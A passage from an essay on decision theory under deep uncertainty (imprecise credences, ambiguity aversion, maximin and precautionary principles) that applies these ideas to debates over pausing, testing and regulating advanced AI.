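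Dilation still causes a practical problem. Suppose a $5 ticket pays $11 if the coin landed heads. Before you look, its expected profit is 50 cents. After you look, with X completely unknown, the expected profit is anywhere from −$5 to $6, and you may no longer want the ticket. You might therefore prefer not to look, even though looking is free. For someone with precise credences, free information never makes the expected result worse.

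### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down free money. Let H be any claim, such as "it will rain tomorrow". You know that someone will offer you two bets in quick succession and that you won't learn anything about H in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Worth taking if the probability of H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | Below 60% |
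| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | Above 40% |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | Anything |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both makes no sense if you care only about money. Nobody with a precise credence has a reason to refuse both, since every probability is either below 60% or above 40%.

Suppose your credence in H is 10% to 80%. Bet A's expected value then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. It seems you could reasonably refuse A and then B, and so miss a sure $5. If your credence is 0.1% to 30%, A's expected value is positive throughout the range, but a bookmaker could change the amounts. If A loses $90 when H is true and wins $15 otherwise, and B wins $95 when H is true and loses $10 otherwise, each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others, and the pair still guarantees $5.

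Elga considers several solutions and rejects them all. One is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you. But if the evidence is too poor to support a credence of 45%, it is hard to see how it could support a price of $45.

Another idea is that refusing A narrows your credence to between 60% and 80%, which commits you to accepting B. By the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make you more confident that it will rain, though your clothes are not evidence about the weather. You could instead plan to accept B when you refuse A, or adopt a rule against refusing both. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When someone offers her B, she stands to win or lose the same amounts whether or not she refused A, so he thinks the earlier refusal can't change what she should do.

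Other philosophers pointed out that one kind of rule for imprecise credences does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Bradley and Steele object that this rule gives implausible advice in other cases, and they defend rules that allow people to refuse both. Another reply is that imprecise credences could still be right even if every decision rule for them failed. People who can't rank two very different goods run into similar trouble over a series of choices, but that doesn't prove they can always rank such goods.

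Sally also knows about both bets in advance, so she can compare whole plans before the first offer. Every member of her committee ranks "take both" $5 above "refuse both", which gives her a good reason not to plan to refuse both. But this doesn't explain why she should keep to her plan once she has refused A, and Elga is right that money alone gives her no reason to.

### Acting without a best guess

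DiGiovanni and Clifton think imprecision has large consequences for people who try to improve the world. DiGiovanni's 2025 essay, which draws heavily on earlier writing with Clifton, illustrates this with an AI pause. A pause could give safety researchers and governments more time. It could also come too early to help with the systems that turn out to be dangerous, or let less careful developers catch up. After much thought, someone might find neither case stronger without finding them exactly equal. If forced to guess, they might say a pause would reduce the risk, but the guess would feel arbitrary. DiGiovanni thinks a person in this position can suspend judgement.

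DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, makes a general argument about impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If you understand the consequences too coarsely, you have no reason to expect the total to be higher, lower or equal, and you shouldn't force yourself to guess.
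3. People do understand the total consequences that coarsely, partly because many possible consequences haven't occurred to them.

DiGiovanni holds that preferring one action to another is justified only if it has a higher expected value according to every member of the set. He thinks no action meets this standard when the whole future counts, so nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds. People can still choose for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion. They can also trust their judgement in everyday decisions, where they understand how things work and have often succeeded before.

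Critics say this proves too much, because people are unaware of many consequences in ordinary life too. DiGiovanni replies that the degree of unawareness matters, and that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details. Others suggest that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out. He answers that not knowing which are larger is no reason to think they are exactly equal. A reader of *Cluelessness* said one can always take a probability-weighted average of the range, but DiGiovanni thinks any weights would be arbitrary.

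*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the argument to radical scepticism. Nobody can force a determined sceptic to accept that the past is any guide to the future, but other people can reasonably keep believing it. On this view, people facing immense uncertainty can still bet on their best chance of being right. That may justify acting on a best guess when someone has one, but it doesn't help the person in the pause example, whose guess seems arbitrary even to them.

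Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition in August that attracted 76 essays about DiGiovanni's argument. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that the conclusion doesn't follow even if credences are imprecise. Suppose a set has two members, who give three actions these expected values:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 |
| Action B | 0 | 10 |
| Action C | 4 | 4 |
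| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

No single action beats C according to both members, but the coin toss does, so at least that preference is justified. Clifton, one of the judges, called this a neat argument but doubted it would give much guidance. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best action according to one member and terrible according to another, under which leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

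Another prizewinner, Magnus Vinding, objected to letting one extreme member of the set prevent a comparison. If an action's expected value runs from −1 to 99 and doing nothing is worth exactly 0, the action doesn't count as better by DiGiovanni's standard. Vinding suggested measuring how strong the overall case for the action is by dividing the distance between the two intervals' midpoints by half the sum of their widths. Here the score is 49/50, or 0.98. A score of 1 would mean that the intervals only just touch.

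The judges said that the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. That is weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni and Clifton were two of the three judges. The third premise is also much easier to accept for the whole future of the universe than for whether an action would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe this century. Even that question can be hard to answer for a pause, though it is easier for tests of dangerous abilities.

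### Choosing the ends of the interval

Someone who gives a probability as "0.1% to 30%" has to defend two questionable numbers instead of one. Surveys can't settle these endpoints, because the range of answers depends on how many extreme answers the analyst excludes.

Sometimes the ends follow from other numbers. Suppose someone gives two steps towards catastrophe probabilities of 60% and 50% but has no idea how the steps are related. The probability of both is then between 10% and 50%:

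max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

Assuming the steps are independent would give 30%, but the evidence doesn't support that assumption. The method is sound, but it requires precise probabilities for the individual steps, and nobody has well-supported ones for AI.

DiGiovanni admits that the exact ends of a set are arbitrary and that people's real beliefs are vaguer than any set, but he still considers a set less arbitrary than a single number. Clifton calls the boundaries "hopelessly fuzzy", and Vinding, in the discussion of *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that there is a smooth gradient between plausible and implausible probabilities. Lyon (2017) develops a model of vague credence for this kind of case. Each probability could belong to the set to some degree, but someone would have to choose the degrees, and using them as weights in an average would produce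 a single credence again.

The harm from this false precision depends on the decision. Suppose the break-even risks from the earlier cost table, 0.01% for testing and 1% for a long halt, apply to AI catastrophe. With a credence of 0.1% to 30%, testing is worthwhile at every probability in the range, but a long halt is worthwhile only above 1%. Neither result changes if the lower end is 0.05% or 0.5%, so nobody needs to defend 0.1% exactly. But testing would no longer be worthwhile across the whole range if it included a probability as low as Thorstad's one in five million. Anyone who argues for testing on the grounds that it is worthwhile across the range has to explain why the evidence rules out a probability that low.

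## Ambiguity aversion

When a wide range of credences doesn't settle a choice, people often show ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. This preference looks like a reason to go slowly with AI, since nobody knows how likely the possible outcomes of much more capable systems are.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example, from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), is an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and you can bet on its colour.

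| You win $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

You first choose between a bet on "red" and a bet on "black", then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Most people choose "red" and then "black or yellow", the two bets with known chances.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let r, b and y be your probabilities for red, black and yellow. Preferring "red" to "black" means r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts r > b.

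*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews decades of experiments that mostly find ambiguity aversion, including among actuaries, executives and trade union leaders.

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain ambiguity aversion. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who likes money should want the higher chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) separates the two attitudes with boxes of marbles. One box pays exactly zero. If half the marbles in the other box are known to win a point and half to lose one, a risk-averse agent takes the zero, but an agent that is only ambiguity-averse has no preference. If the agent hasn't been told what those marbles are worth, the ambiguity-averse agent takes the zero.

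Ambiguity aversion also differs from having an imprecise credence, which is a belief state rather than a preference. Someone with a wide set of probabilities might judge each option by its best case and so prefer ambiguous options.

### Two ways to calculate it

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known formula in 1989. Their rule, maxmin expected utility, is to choose the option whose lowest expected value, across a set of probabilities, is highest. If C is the set and u(f) is the value of what option f delivers, then

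V(f) = min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)]

where Eₚ is the expected value according to p. Unlike plain maximin, the rule still uses probabilities. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, "red" scores 1/3 and "black" scores 0, because the urn might contain no black balls. "Red or yellow" scores 1/3 and "black or yellow" scores 2/3. The set doesn't have to be this wide. The usual choices follow whenever the chance of black could be either below or above 1/3.

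The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, weights every member of the set:

V(f) = Σ M(p) × φ(Eₚ[u(f)])

Here M(p) is how likely you think it is that p is correct, and φ is a curve that makes low expected values count for more. Suppose you think the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root. "Red" scores √(1/3), or 0.58, and "black" scores ½√(2/3) + ½√0, or 0.41. "Red or yellow" scores 0.79 and "black or yellow" scores 0.82, so you make the usual choices. Your overall probability of black is exactly 1/3, so a person with precise beliefs can be ambiguity-averse too.

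### Sir Percy and the Bayesian

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued about maxmin expected utility with a friend he calls Sir Percy, in a series of posts ending with *Knightian uncertainty*. Soares sides with the Bayesian, who gives every claim a single credence and maximises expected value.

Their main example resembles Elga's two bets. Percy's credence that a coin landed heads ranges from 40% to 60%. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads, and another offers the same for tails. Percy refuses either bet alone, because with a 40% chance of winning he would lose 6 cents on average, but he accepts both together because they guarantee a 10-cent profit. Soares puts heads at 50%, so he would take either bet for an expected profit of 5 cents. He asks Percy, "Why ain't you rich?" Percy answers that he does better in the worst case.

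Soares objects that the rule doesn't provide the caution people want from it. In one of his examples, you face one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average $3) | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average $5) |
| Drawer B | $2 for certain | $10 for certain |

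The lowest expected value is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so Percy opens A and almost certainly loses $1,000. A Bayesian who valued every dollar equally and knew they had Box 1 would do the same, so this recklessness isn't unique to Percy. But the example shows that the rule protects people from unknown odds, not from bad ones. If extinction were the only thing at stake, Percy would prefer a known risk of 20% to one that might be anywhere from 0.1% to 30%.

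Soares instead bases caution on the value of the outcomes. Suppose each coin bet costs $1,000,000 and pays $2,000,001. He would refuse either bet alone but accept the pair for a certain profit of $1, because losing a million dollars would hurt him far more than winning a million would help. This explains Percy's choices without ambiguity aversion, but not people's choices with Ellsberg's urn, where the prizes are the same.

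He also says Percy treats nature as an opponent who always settles the unknown against him, whatever the evidence. This objection is too strong when evidence can narrow the set. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that as an agent learns, the members of its set converge, so taking the worst one makes less difference. The objection has more force when the set can't narrow, as with the belief inertia described earlier.

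Soares's most extreme case is a tennis match that has already finished. Percy thinks his credence in a win for Anabel, one of the players, should be either 0% or 100%, but he doesn't know which. He would refuse odds of a billion to one on whichever player he liked, because either player might have lost. This depends on judging a bet by its worst member alone. Ellsberg had suggested a milder rule, which mixes a person's best estimate with the worst case:

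V(f) = ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value)

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate. If Percy's best estimate were 50% and ρ were 0.6, he would take the tennis bet. He would also take either of the original coin bets, which would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6, or 0.6 cents.

### Free information and broken plans

Ambiguity aversion causes more trouble when people make choices in sequence. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of the two 50-cent bets Percy gets, and he has to accept or refuse before the toss. Whatever the chance of heads on the mysterious coin, he has a 50% chance of winning, so he accepts for an expected 5 cents. But if he sees how the fair coin lands before deciding, he knows which bet he has and refuses it. He is therefore better off, by his own standards, if he doesn't learn the result before he decides.

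Machina and Siniscalchi describe a version of Ellsberg's urn in which the person reverses a plan. You can stop at once and take a 50% chance of $100. If you continue, someone draws a ball and tells you whether it is yellow. If it is, you get $100; otherwise you bet on red or black for the same prize.

1. Before the draw, "continue, then bet on black" wins with any black or yellow ball, a known chance of 2/3. "Continue, then bet on red" might win only 1/3 of the time. The best plan is to continue and bet on black.
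2. Suppose the ball isn't yellow. Red now has at least a 1/3 chance, and black might have none, so you switch to red.
3. If you foresee the switch, continuing amounts to the plan that might win only 1/3 of the time. You stop and take the 50% chance, although a chance of 2/3 was available.

A Bayesian who expects equal numbers of black and yellow balls doesn't have this problem. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, they consider red and black equally likely, so they have no reason to drop the plan.

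Theorists have proposed several repairs. Some allow only sets of probabilities that can't produce a reversal in the given sequence of choices, which rules out the natural set for this urn. Others let you stick with black because you would have won $100 on yellow, even though yellow is no longer possible. Siniscalchi instead favours foreseeing that you will switch and accepting the 50%.

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that consequences like these count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They say most economists would find it absurd to avoid information or to let irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Someone who expects to abandon a good plan after seeing a result has a reason not to look. But they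 end up with a worse chance than the Bayesian, and a government that reasoned this way about AI might have a reason to avoid the results of a safety test.

### Preference or bias

The mathematician Howard Raiffa gave an early argument that the usual choices are a mistake. Suppose a fair coin gives you a bet on "red" if it lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. A second fair coin gives you a bet on "black" for heads and on "red or yellow" for tails. If you prefer each of the first coin's bets to the matching bet on the second, you should apparently prefer the first coin. Yet both coins give you exactly a 50% chance of $100 whichever ball is drawn, so Raiffa concluded that "Something must give!" A defender of the usual choices can reply that tossing the second coin cancels the ambiguity in its two bets, so disliking each bet separately is no reason to dislike the mixture.

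Suspicion explains some ambiguity aversion. *Knightian uncertainty* gives the example of someone who flips a coin, looks at it and keeps the result secret. You should still put heads at 50%, but you shouldn't offer to take either side of a bet with that person, because they know which side wins. A Bayesian would be just as wary of such bets. The same wariness applies when an AI company asks the public to accept a risk that the company knows more about.

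Several findings in Machina and Siniscalchi's review suggest that ambiguity aversion is not a settled preference. It shrinks a lot when people price each bet separately instead of comparing them. In one experiment, people who correctly treated a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery were usually neutral about ambiguity. People also tend to dislike ambiguity about a small chance of loss but like it when they have only a small chance of escaping a loss, perhaps because that chance might be better than it looks. If AI risk follows this pattern, ambiguity would frighten someone with a p(doom) of 1% but comfort someone with a p(doom) of 95%.

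However, Ellsberg reported that some experts stuck to their choices after thinking hard about the axioms they were breaking. Soares thinks the aversion is a bias but accepts that Percy's rule can be a useful habit for people, who tend to be overconfident.

### Choosing on behalf of others

The philosophers Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve argue that ambiguity matters morally when one person chooses for another. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian 2019) illustrates their view with Ann, who will go blind without treatment. Her doctor can use an established treatment that works half the time or a new one whose chance of success is unknown. Rowe and Voorhoeve assume that a rational person may, but need not, dislike ambiguity. They think that facing ambiguity is a burden that makes Ann's prospects worse, so the doctor should choose the established treatment.

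They also care about ambiguity for a whole population. If a new treatment will cure exactly one of two patients, each patient's outcome is ambiguous but the total number of cures is known. If it will cure both or neither, the total is ambiguous too. Extinction from AI is like the second case, because everybody would share the result.

Jabarian replies with a treatment made of two doses, which he represents as two draws from an urn, replacing the ball each time. Ann is cured if the colours match. With 50 red and 50 black balls, the chance of a match is 1/2. With an unknown share p of red balls, it is

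p² + (1 − p)² ≥ 1/2

If p is 80%, for example, the chance is 68%. The unknown urn is never worse and usually better, so a doctor who avoids it because they dislike ambiguity makes a mistake.

This refutes a policy of always avoiding the unfamiliar medicine, but not maxmin expected utility, which applies to the whole treatment. The lowest chance with the unknown urn is 1/2, the same as with the known one, so the rule gives the doctor no reason to avoid it.

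Jabarian's other objection is more persuasive. If Ann would accept the ambiguity for the chance of a better life, her doctor has no good reason to impose caution on her. With AI, some people would accept an unknown danger for the chance of a cure they need, and others would refuse it, but they all have to live under the same policy.

### Which option is ambiguous?

Ambiguity aversion favours caution about AI only if developing AI is the more ambiguous option. Sceptics say that restricting AI also has unknown effects. Restrictions could delay medical advances, help rivals who ignore them, or concentrate power in a few licensed companies and the governments that supervise those companies.

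The verdict can reverse depending on which option someone treats as the known baseline. Suppose a set of probabilities has two members, and developing AI is 20 units worse than restricting it under member 1 but 30 units better under member 2. The table gives three assignments of expected values that fit those differences.

| Treated as known | Develop: members 1 and 2 | Restrict: members 1 and 2 | Maxmin expected utility favours |
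|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | −20 and 30 | 0 and 0 | Restriction |
| Development | 0 and 0 | 20 and −30 | Development |
| Neither | −10 and 15 | 10 and −15 | Development |

A Bayesian would make the same choice in every row, because only the differences between developing and restricting AI matter to them. They would develop AI if they gave member 1 a weight below 60%, and restrict it if the weight were above 60%. Someone using maxmin expected utility can get either answer by choosing the baseline.

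Both sides can call their baseline the status quo. A person worried about AI can mean the world with today's systems, which people have had some time to observe, while a sceptic can mean continued technological progress, which has a much longer record. But the effects of superintelligence remain unknown despite the long record of progress, as do the effects of a worldwide halt despite experience with today's systems.

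A fairer method is to estimate the whole outcome of each option, including catastrophes and lost benefits, for every member of the set, instead of setting one option to zero. Both options will then probably be ambiguous. Lost benefits alone would have to be enormous to outweigh a 30% risk of extinction, so the sceptic's best argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restriction would increase the risk. If the highest risk in the set were 30% with development and 35% with restriction, and nothing else differed, ambiguity aversion would favour development.

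The answer also depends on the restriction. A requirement to test new models changes much less than a worldwide halt, so its effects are probably easier to predict. Someone who dislikes ambiguity could reasonably support the tests and oppose the halt.

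## Maximin and the precautionary principle

Unlike maxmin expected utility, plain maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. Formally, it selects the option a with the highest value of

W(a) = min over s of u(a, s)

where s covers every situation that might turn out to be real, and u(a, s) is the value of choosing a in that situation. No probability appears in the formula, so a disaster counts the same whether its chance is one in two or one in a trillion. People using the rule don't even have to say how much worse one outcome is than another, only which is worse.

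The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example with two options. The first is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in the other, and the second is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome, 6, is better than the second's, 5. It does so even if the first scenario has a 99% chance, which would give the first option an expected value of 6.99 and the second 14.9.

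The economist John Harsanyi made the classic objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, you would have to fly. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of leaving is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, you should therefore stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the better job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

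Harsanyi thought it extremely irrational to base a decision entirely on very unlikely disasters. He conceded that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thought it did so only when maximising expected utility would give about the same result.

People can give bad outcomes extra weight without going as far as maximin. Someone who treated a one in 10 million chance of a crash as two in 10 million would be more cautious than Harsanyi, but would still fly to Chicago. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends paying more attention to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are exact, and argues that this is a better basis for precaution than ambiguity aversion.

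### Rawls's three conditions

Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Rawls argued that they would use maximin, but he didn't recommend it for most decisions. Sunstein sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought it made sense:

1. The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
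2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

The Chicago example doesn't meet the first two conditions, since airlines have good accident records and the better job matters a lot to you. It therefore refutes maximin as a general rule but not Rawls's limited use of it. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) also distinguishes maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty from maximin as a standard of fairness between people, calling them "two very different things". The dispute about AI catastrophe concerns the rule for choosing.

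In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle for public policy. Under this principle, governments should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold. In his example, you choose between two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second seems the sensible choice.

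Gardiner added that the outcomes must be "realistic", so that nobody has to take precautions against fantasies. He thought climate change met all the conditions, because its effects might be catastrophic and stabilising emissions would be expensive but manageable.

### Do the conditions hold for advanced AI?

The first condition largely holds for extinction, because nobody has an estimate that a sceptic would have to accept. But advocates who rely on this condition can't also rely on a p(doom) of 10%. The third condition holds too, since human extinction is intolerable if anything is.

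The second condition is much harder to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. People who are healthy and comfortable might care little about those gains, but someone with an incurable disease has no secure minimum. Halting AI wouldn't guarantee everyone else's present standard of living either, because wars and pandemics would still happen.

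One reply is that a pause only postpones the gains. That is a good answer for a short pause, even though some people would die waiting, but a less convincing one for an indefinite pause.

The economist Jonathan Aldred also replies that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Almost everyone would agree that no amount of growth is worth certain extinction, but the real choice involves a chance of extinction. If no gain can outweigh even the smallest chance, Harsanyi's objection applies again. If gains can outweigh a small enough chance, people need some idea of how likely extinction is.

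Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic raises a similar problem. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a claim about its probability. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that people need evidence to call a threat realistic, and that they could express it as a probability, if only a rough one. He therefore interprets Rawls's first condition as requiring that probabilities be unclear rather than absent.

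In Hopster's version, a threat must first meet a minimum standard of plausibility. Once it does, the greater the possible harm, the less evidence is needed to justify precautions. Without that first step, someone could justify a ban on 5G phone networks just by imagining a terrible enough disease.

The philosopher David Resnik tries to keep plausibility separate from probability. He holds that a threat can be plausible because it has precedents or fits what scientists already know, even if they think it almost impossible. But if the test admits almost impossible threats, policy would again depend on remote disasters. Hopster's reading is better, but under it maximin can't replace the argument about probability. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in five million, as Thorstad did, can say that it falls below the threshold.

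It may also be unclear whether a threat meets the threshold for precaution. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this problem in a debate about protecting AI systems that might be able to suffer. The proposed precautions apply to any system with a significant probability of sentience. However, researchers disagree about which signs of consciousness count and whether they apply to AI, so nobody can be confident whether a system meets the threshold.

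Poor evidence can count for or against precaution. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson think doubts about a risk estimate should make us more careful, because the outcome could be worse than estimated. Hopster agrees when the doubts make a worse outcome realistic. When the worst case is fixed, he instead multiplies the estimated probability by the probability that the estimate is sound, so weaker evidence makes the threat less credible. But this calculation leaves out the chance of disaster if the estimate is unsound, which the formula for model error includes.

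### Tokson's case for regulating AI now

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, used maximin to answer Narayanan and Kapoor. His article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024), points out that policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Tokson argues that when a new technology brings a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He therefore wants meaningful AI regulation now, and called a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for frontier developers a small step in the right direction. The state's governor vetoed the bill later in the month the article was published.

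Tokson is right that governments don't need an exact probability before they act. His use of maximin is less convincing. He accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms it prevents, but maximin doesn't weigh benefits against harms. He says that experts can estimate the risk by using precedents, such as invasive species that wiped out native ones, to estimate the probability of each step, and then multiplying those probabilities. If those estimates are good enough to guide policy, governments can use expected value instead of maximin.

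Tokson could reply, like Hopster, that the estimates are only good enough to show that the threat is credible. His evidence is that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. But in the AI Impacts survey, the median reached 10% in only one version of the question. Even the more usual median of 5% would meet most thresholds for a credible threat, provided the experts' estimates deserve some trust.

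Maximin also has a problem as a basis for safety rules. Such rules would probably make extinction less likely but not impossible, so the worst case is extinction with or without them. Strict maximin ignores how likely the worst case is, so it can't support the kind of law Tokson had in mind.

### The costs of removing the worst case

*Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general but says it may make sense under Knightian uncertainty. Even then, Sunstein sees three problems with trying to eliminate the worst case.

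The first is cost. He imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and just as many lesser dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. Maximin would require the society to spend heavily to prevent each catastrophe, and preventing just one might leave it no money for the lesser dangers that are almost certain.

Precautions may also prevent what Sunstein calls "miracles", extraordinary benefits with a low or unknown probability. AI that cured most diseases would be one. People who worry about remote disasters need a reason to care less about remote miracles. One good reason is that a delayed miracle might still happen, while extinction is permanent.

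The last problem is that precautions can create uncertain risks of their own. A halt to AI development might lead to war between countries that try to enforce it and countries that refuse, and nobody has a reliable probability for that either.

Sunstein rejects the common objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. The objection assumes that the chooser has probabilities and ignores them, but under pure Knightian uncertainty there are none to ignore. He still thinks people should compare the sizes of the outcomes. Suppose one option could bring anything from −5 to 10, and another anything from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first, but this is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a lot, for example because it is a matter of life and death.

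He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and following the rule requires giving up little. Despite his objections, he considers strong protective measures reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

Past cases give some support to both sides. Gardiner suggested genetically modified crops as a case for maximin, and Elster suggested nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. But the philosopher Daniel Steel found that governments have often responded too late to real dangers. He also found that many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved little or no regulation. In one, the US had only required a warning label on products containing saccharin.

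### When both options can end in disaster

Maximin can even recommend against a precaution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but will harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake is worth −12 and the harm to animals −5.

| | Treatment would save the lake | Lake would recover anyway | Lake would die anyway |
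|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of the treatment is −17. The treatment's worst outcome is lower because it might fail and also harm the animals. Hansson accepts this result and regards doing nothing as the more cautious choice, although many people would call the treatment the precaution.

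A halt to AI development could have the same problem. If the halt fails, people might lose AI's benefits for several years and then go extinct anyway, which is slightly worse than extinction alone. Maximin would then favour continued development, even if the halt reduced the chance of extinction from 30% to 1%. Supporters of a halt can use maximin to justify it only if they assume that a halt can't end in extinction or anything equally bad.

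If halting leads to a different kind of disaster, people need to decide which disaster is worse. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon found this easy for climate change. If precautions turn out to be unnecessary, the worst result is wasted money, but without precautions the Earth might become almost uninhabitable. With AI, the worst result of a halt might be a war, or a permanent dictatorship run by whoever enforces the halt. People would disagree about whether a permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction.

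*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) ranks four outcomes of building extremely powerful AI. From best to worst, they are AI that shares human goals and stays under control, AI that shares those goals but escapes control, AI that has different goals but stays under control, and AI that has different goals and escapes control. The ranking leaves out disasters that might follow from not building AI, so it can't settle whether to halt development.

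Even if people agreed on how to rank outcomes, maximin could lead to bad decisions. If they ranked extinction as slightly worse than permanent dictatorship, maximin would require them to accept a near certainty of dictatorship to avoid a one in a billion chance of extinction.

Some advocates of precaution appeal to outcomes that nobody has thought of, on the grounds that most surprises from a new technology will be unpleasant. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) states formally when this argument works. It groups the unforeseen outcomes together and gives them a weight, w. If d is the least amount by which the safe option would do better in those outcomes, one version of the rule favours the safe option when

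w × d > the risky option's weighted advantage in the known outcomes

If that advantage is 10 and w is 0.2, d must be more than 50. For AI, the difficulty is justifying d. A worldwide halt would also be unprecedented and could bring bad surprises of its own, so d might even be negative.

### Weak and strong precautionary principles

The precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions, and most of them don't mention maximin. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares three definitions, from weakest to strongest.

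| Form | What it says | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | A lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage | Not mentioned |
| Strong (Wingspread Statement, 1998) | People should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect | On whoever proposes the activity |
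| Super-strong (Blackwelder, 2002) | People should prevent an activity that risks significant damage until evidence shows that the damage won't occur | On whoever proposes the activity, who must in effect prove it safe |

The weak form would let a government require safety tests without first proving that AI could cause extinction. The super-strong form would stop frontier development, because nobody can prove that a very capable system will never do serious damage. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses practices in navigation to argue that precautions are too varied to rank by strength.

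Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Regulation can endanger health too, for example by delaying a medicine, so a principle that forbids every such risk forbids both regulating and not regulating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that most versions cover only severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This reply works less well for AI, because people on both sides claim that the other side's policy could lead to catastrophe.

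He also considers weak versions trivial, since everyone already agrees that governments can act without absolute proof. But some people in the AI debate do argue for waiting. According to Druzin and colleagues, the legal scholar John McGinnis wants to postpone regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. Under the weak principle, uncertainty alone would not justify that delay, but McGinnis could still argue that regulation would cost too much.

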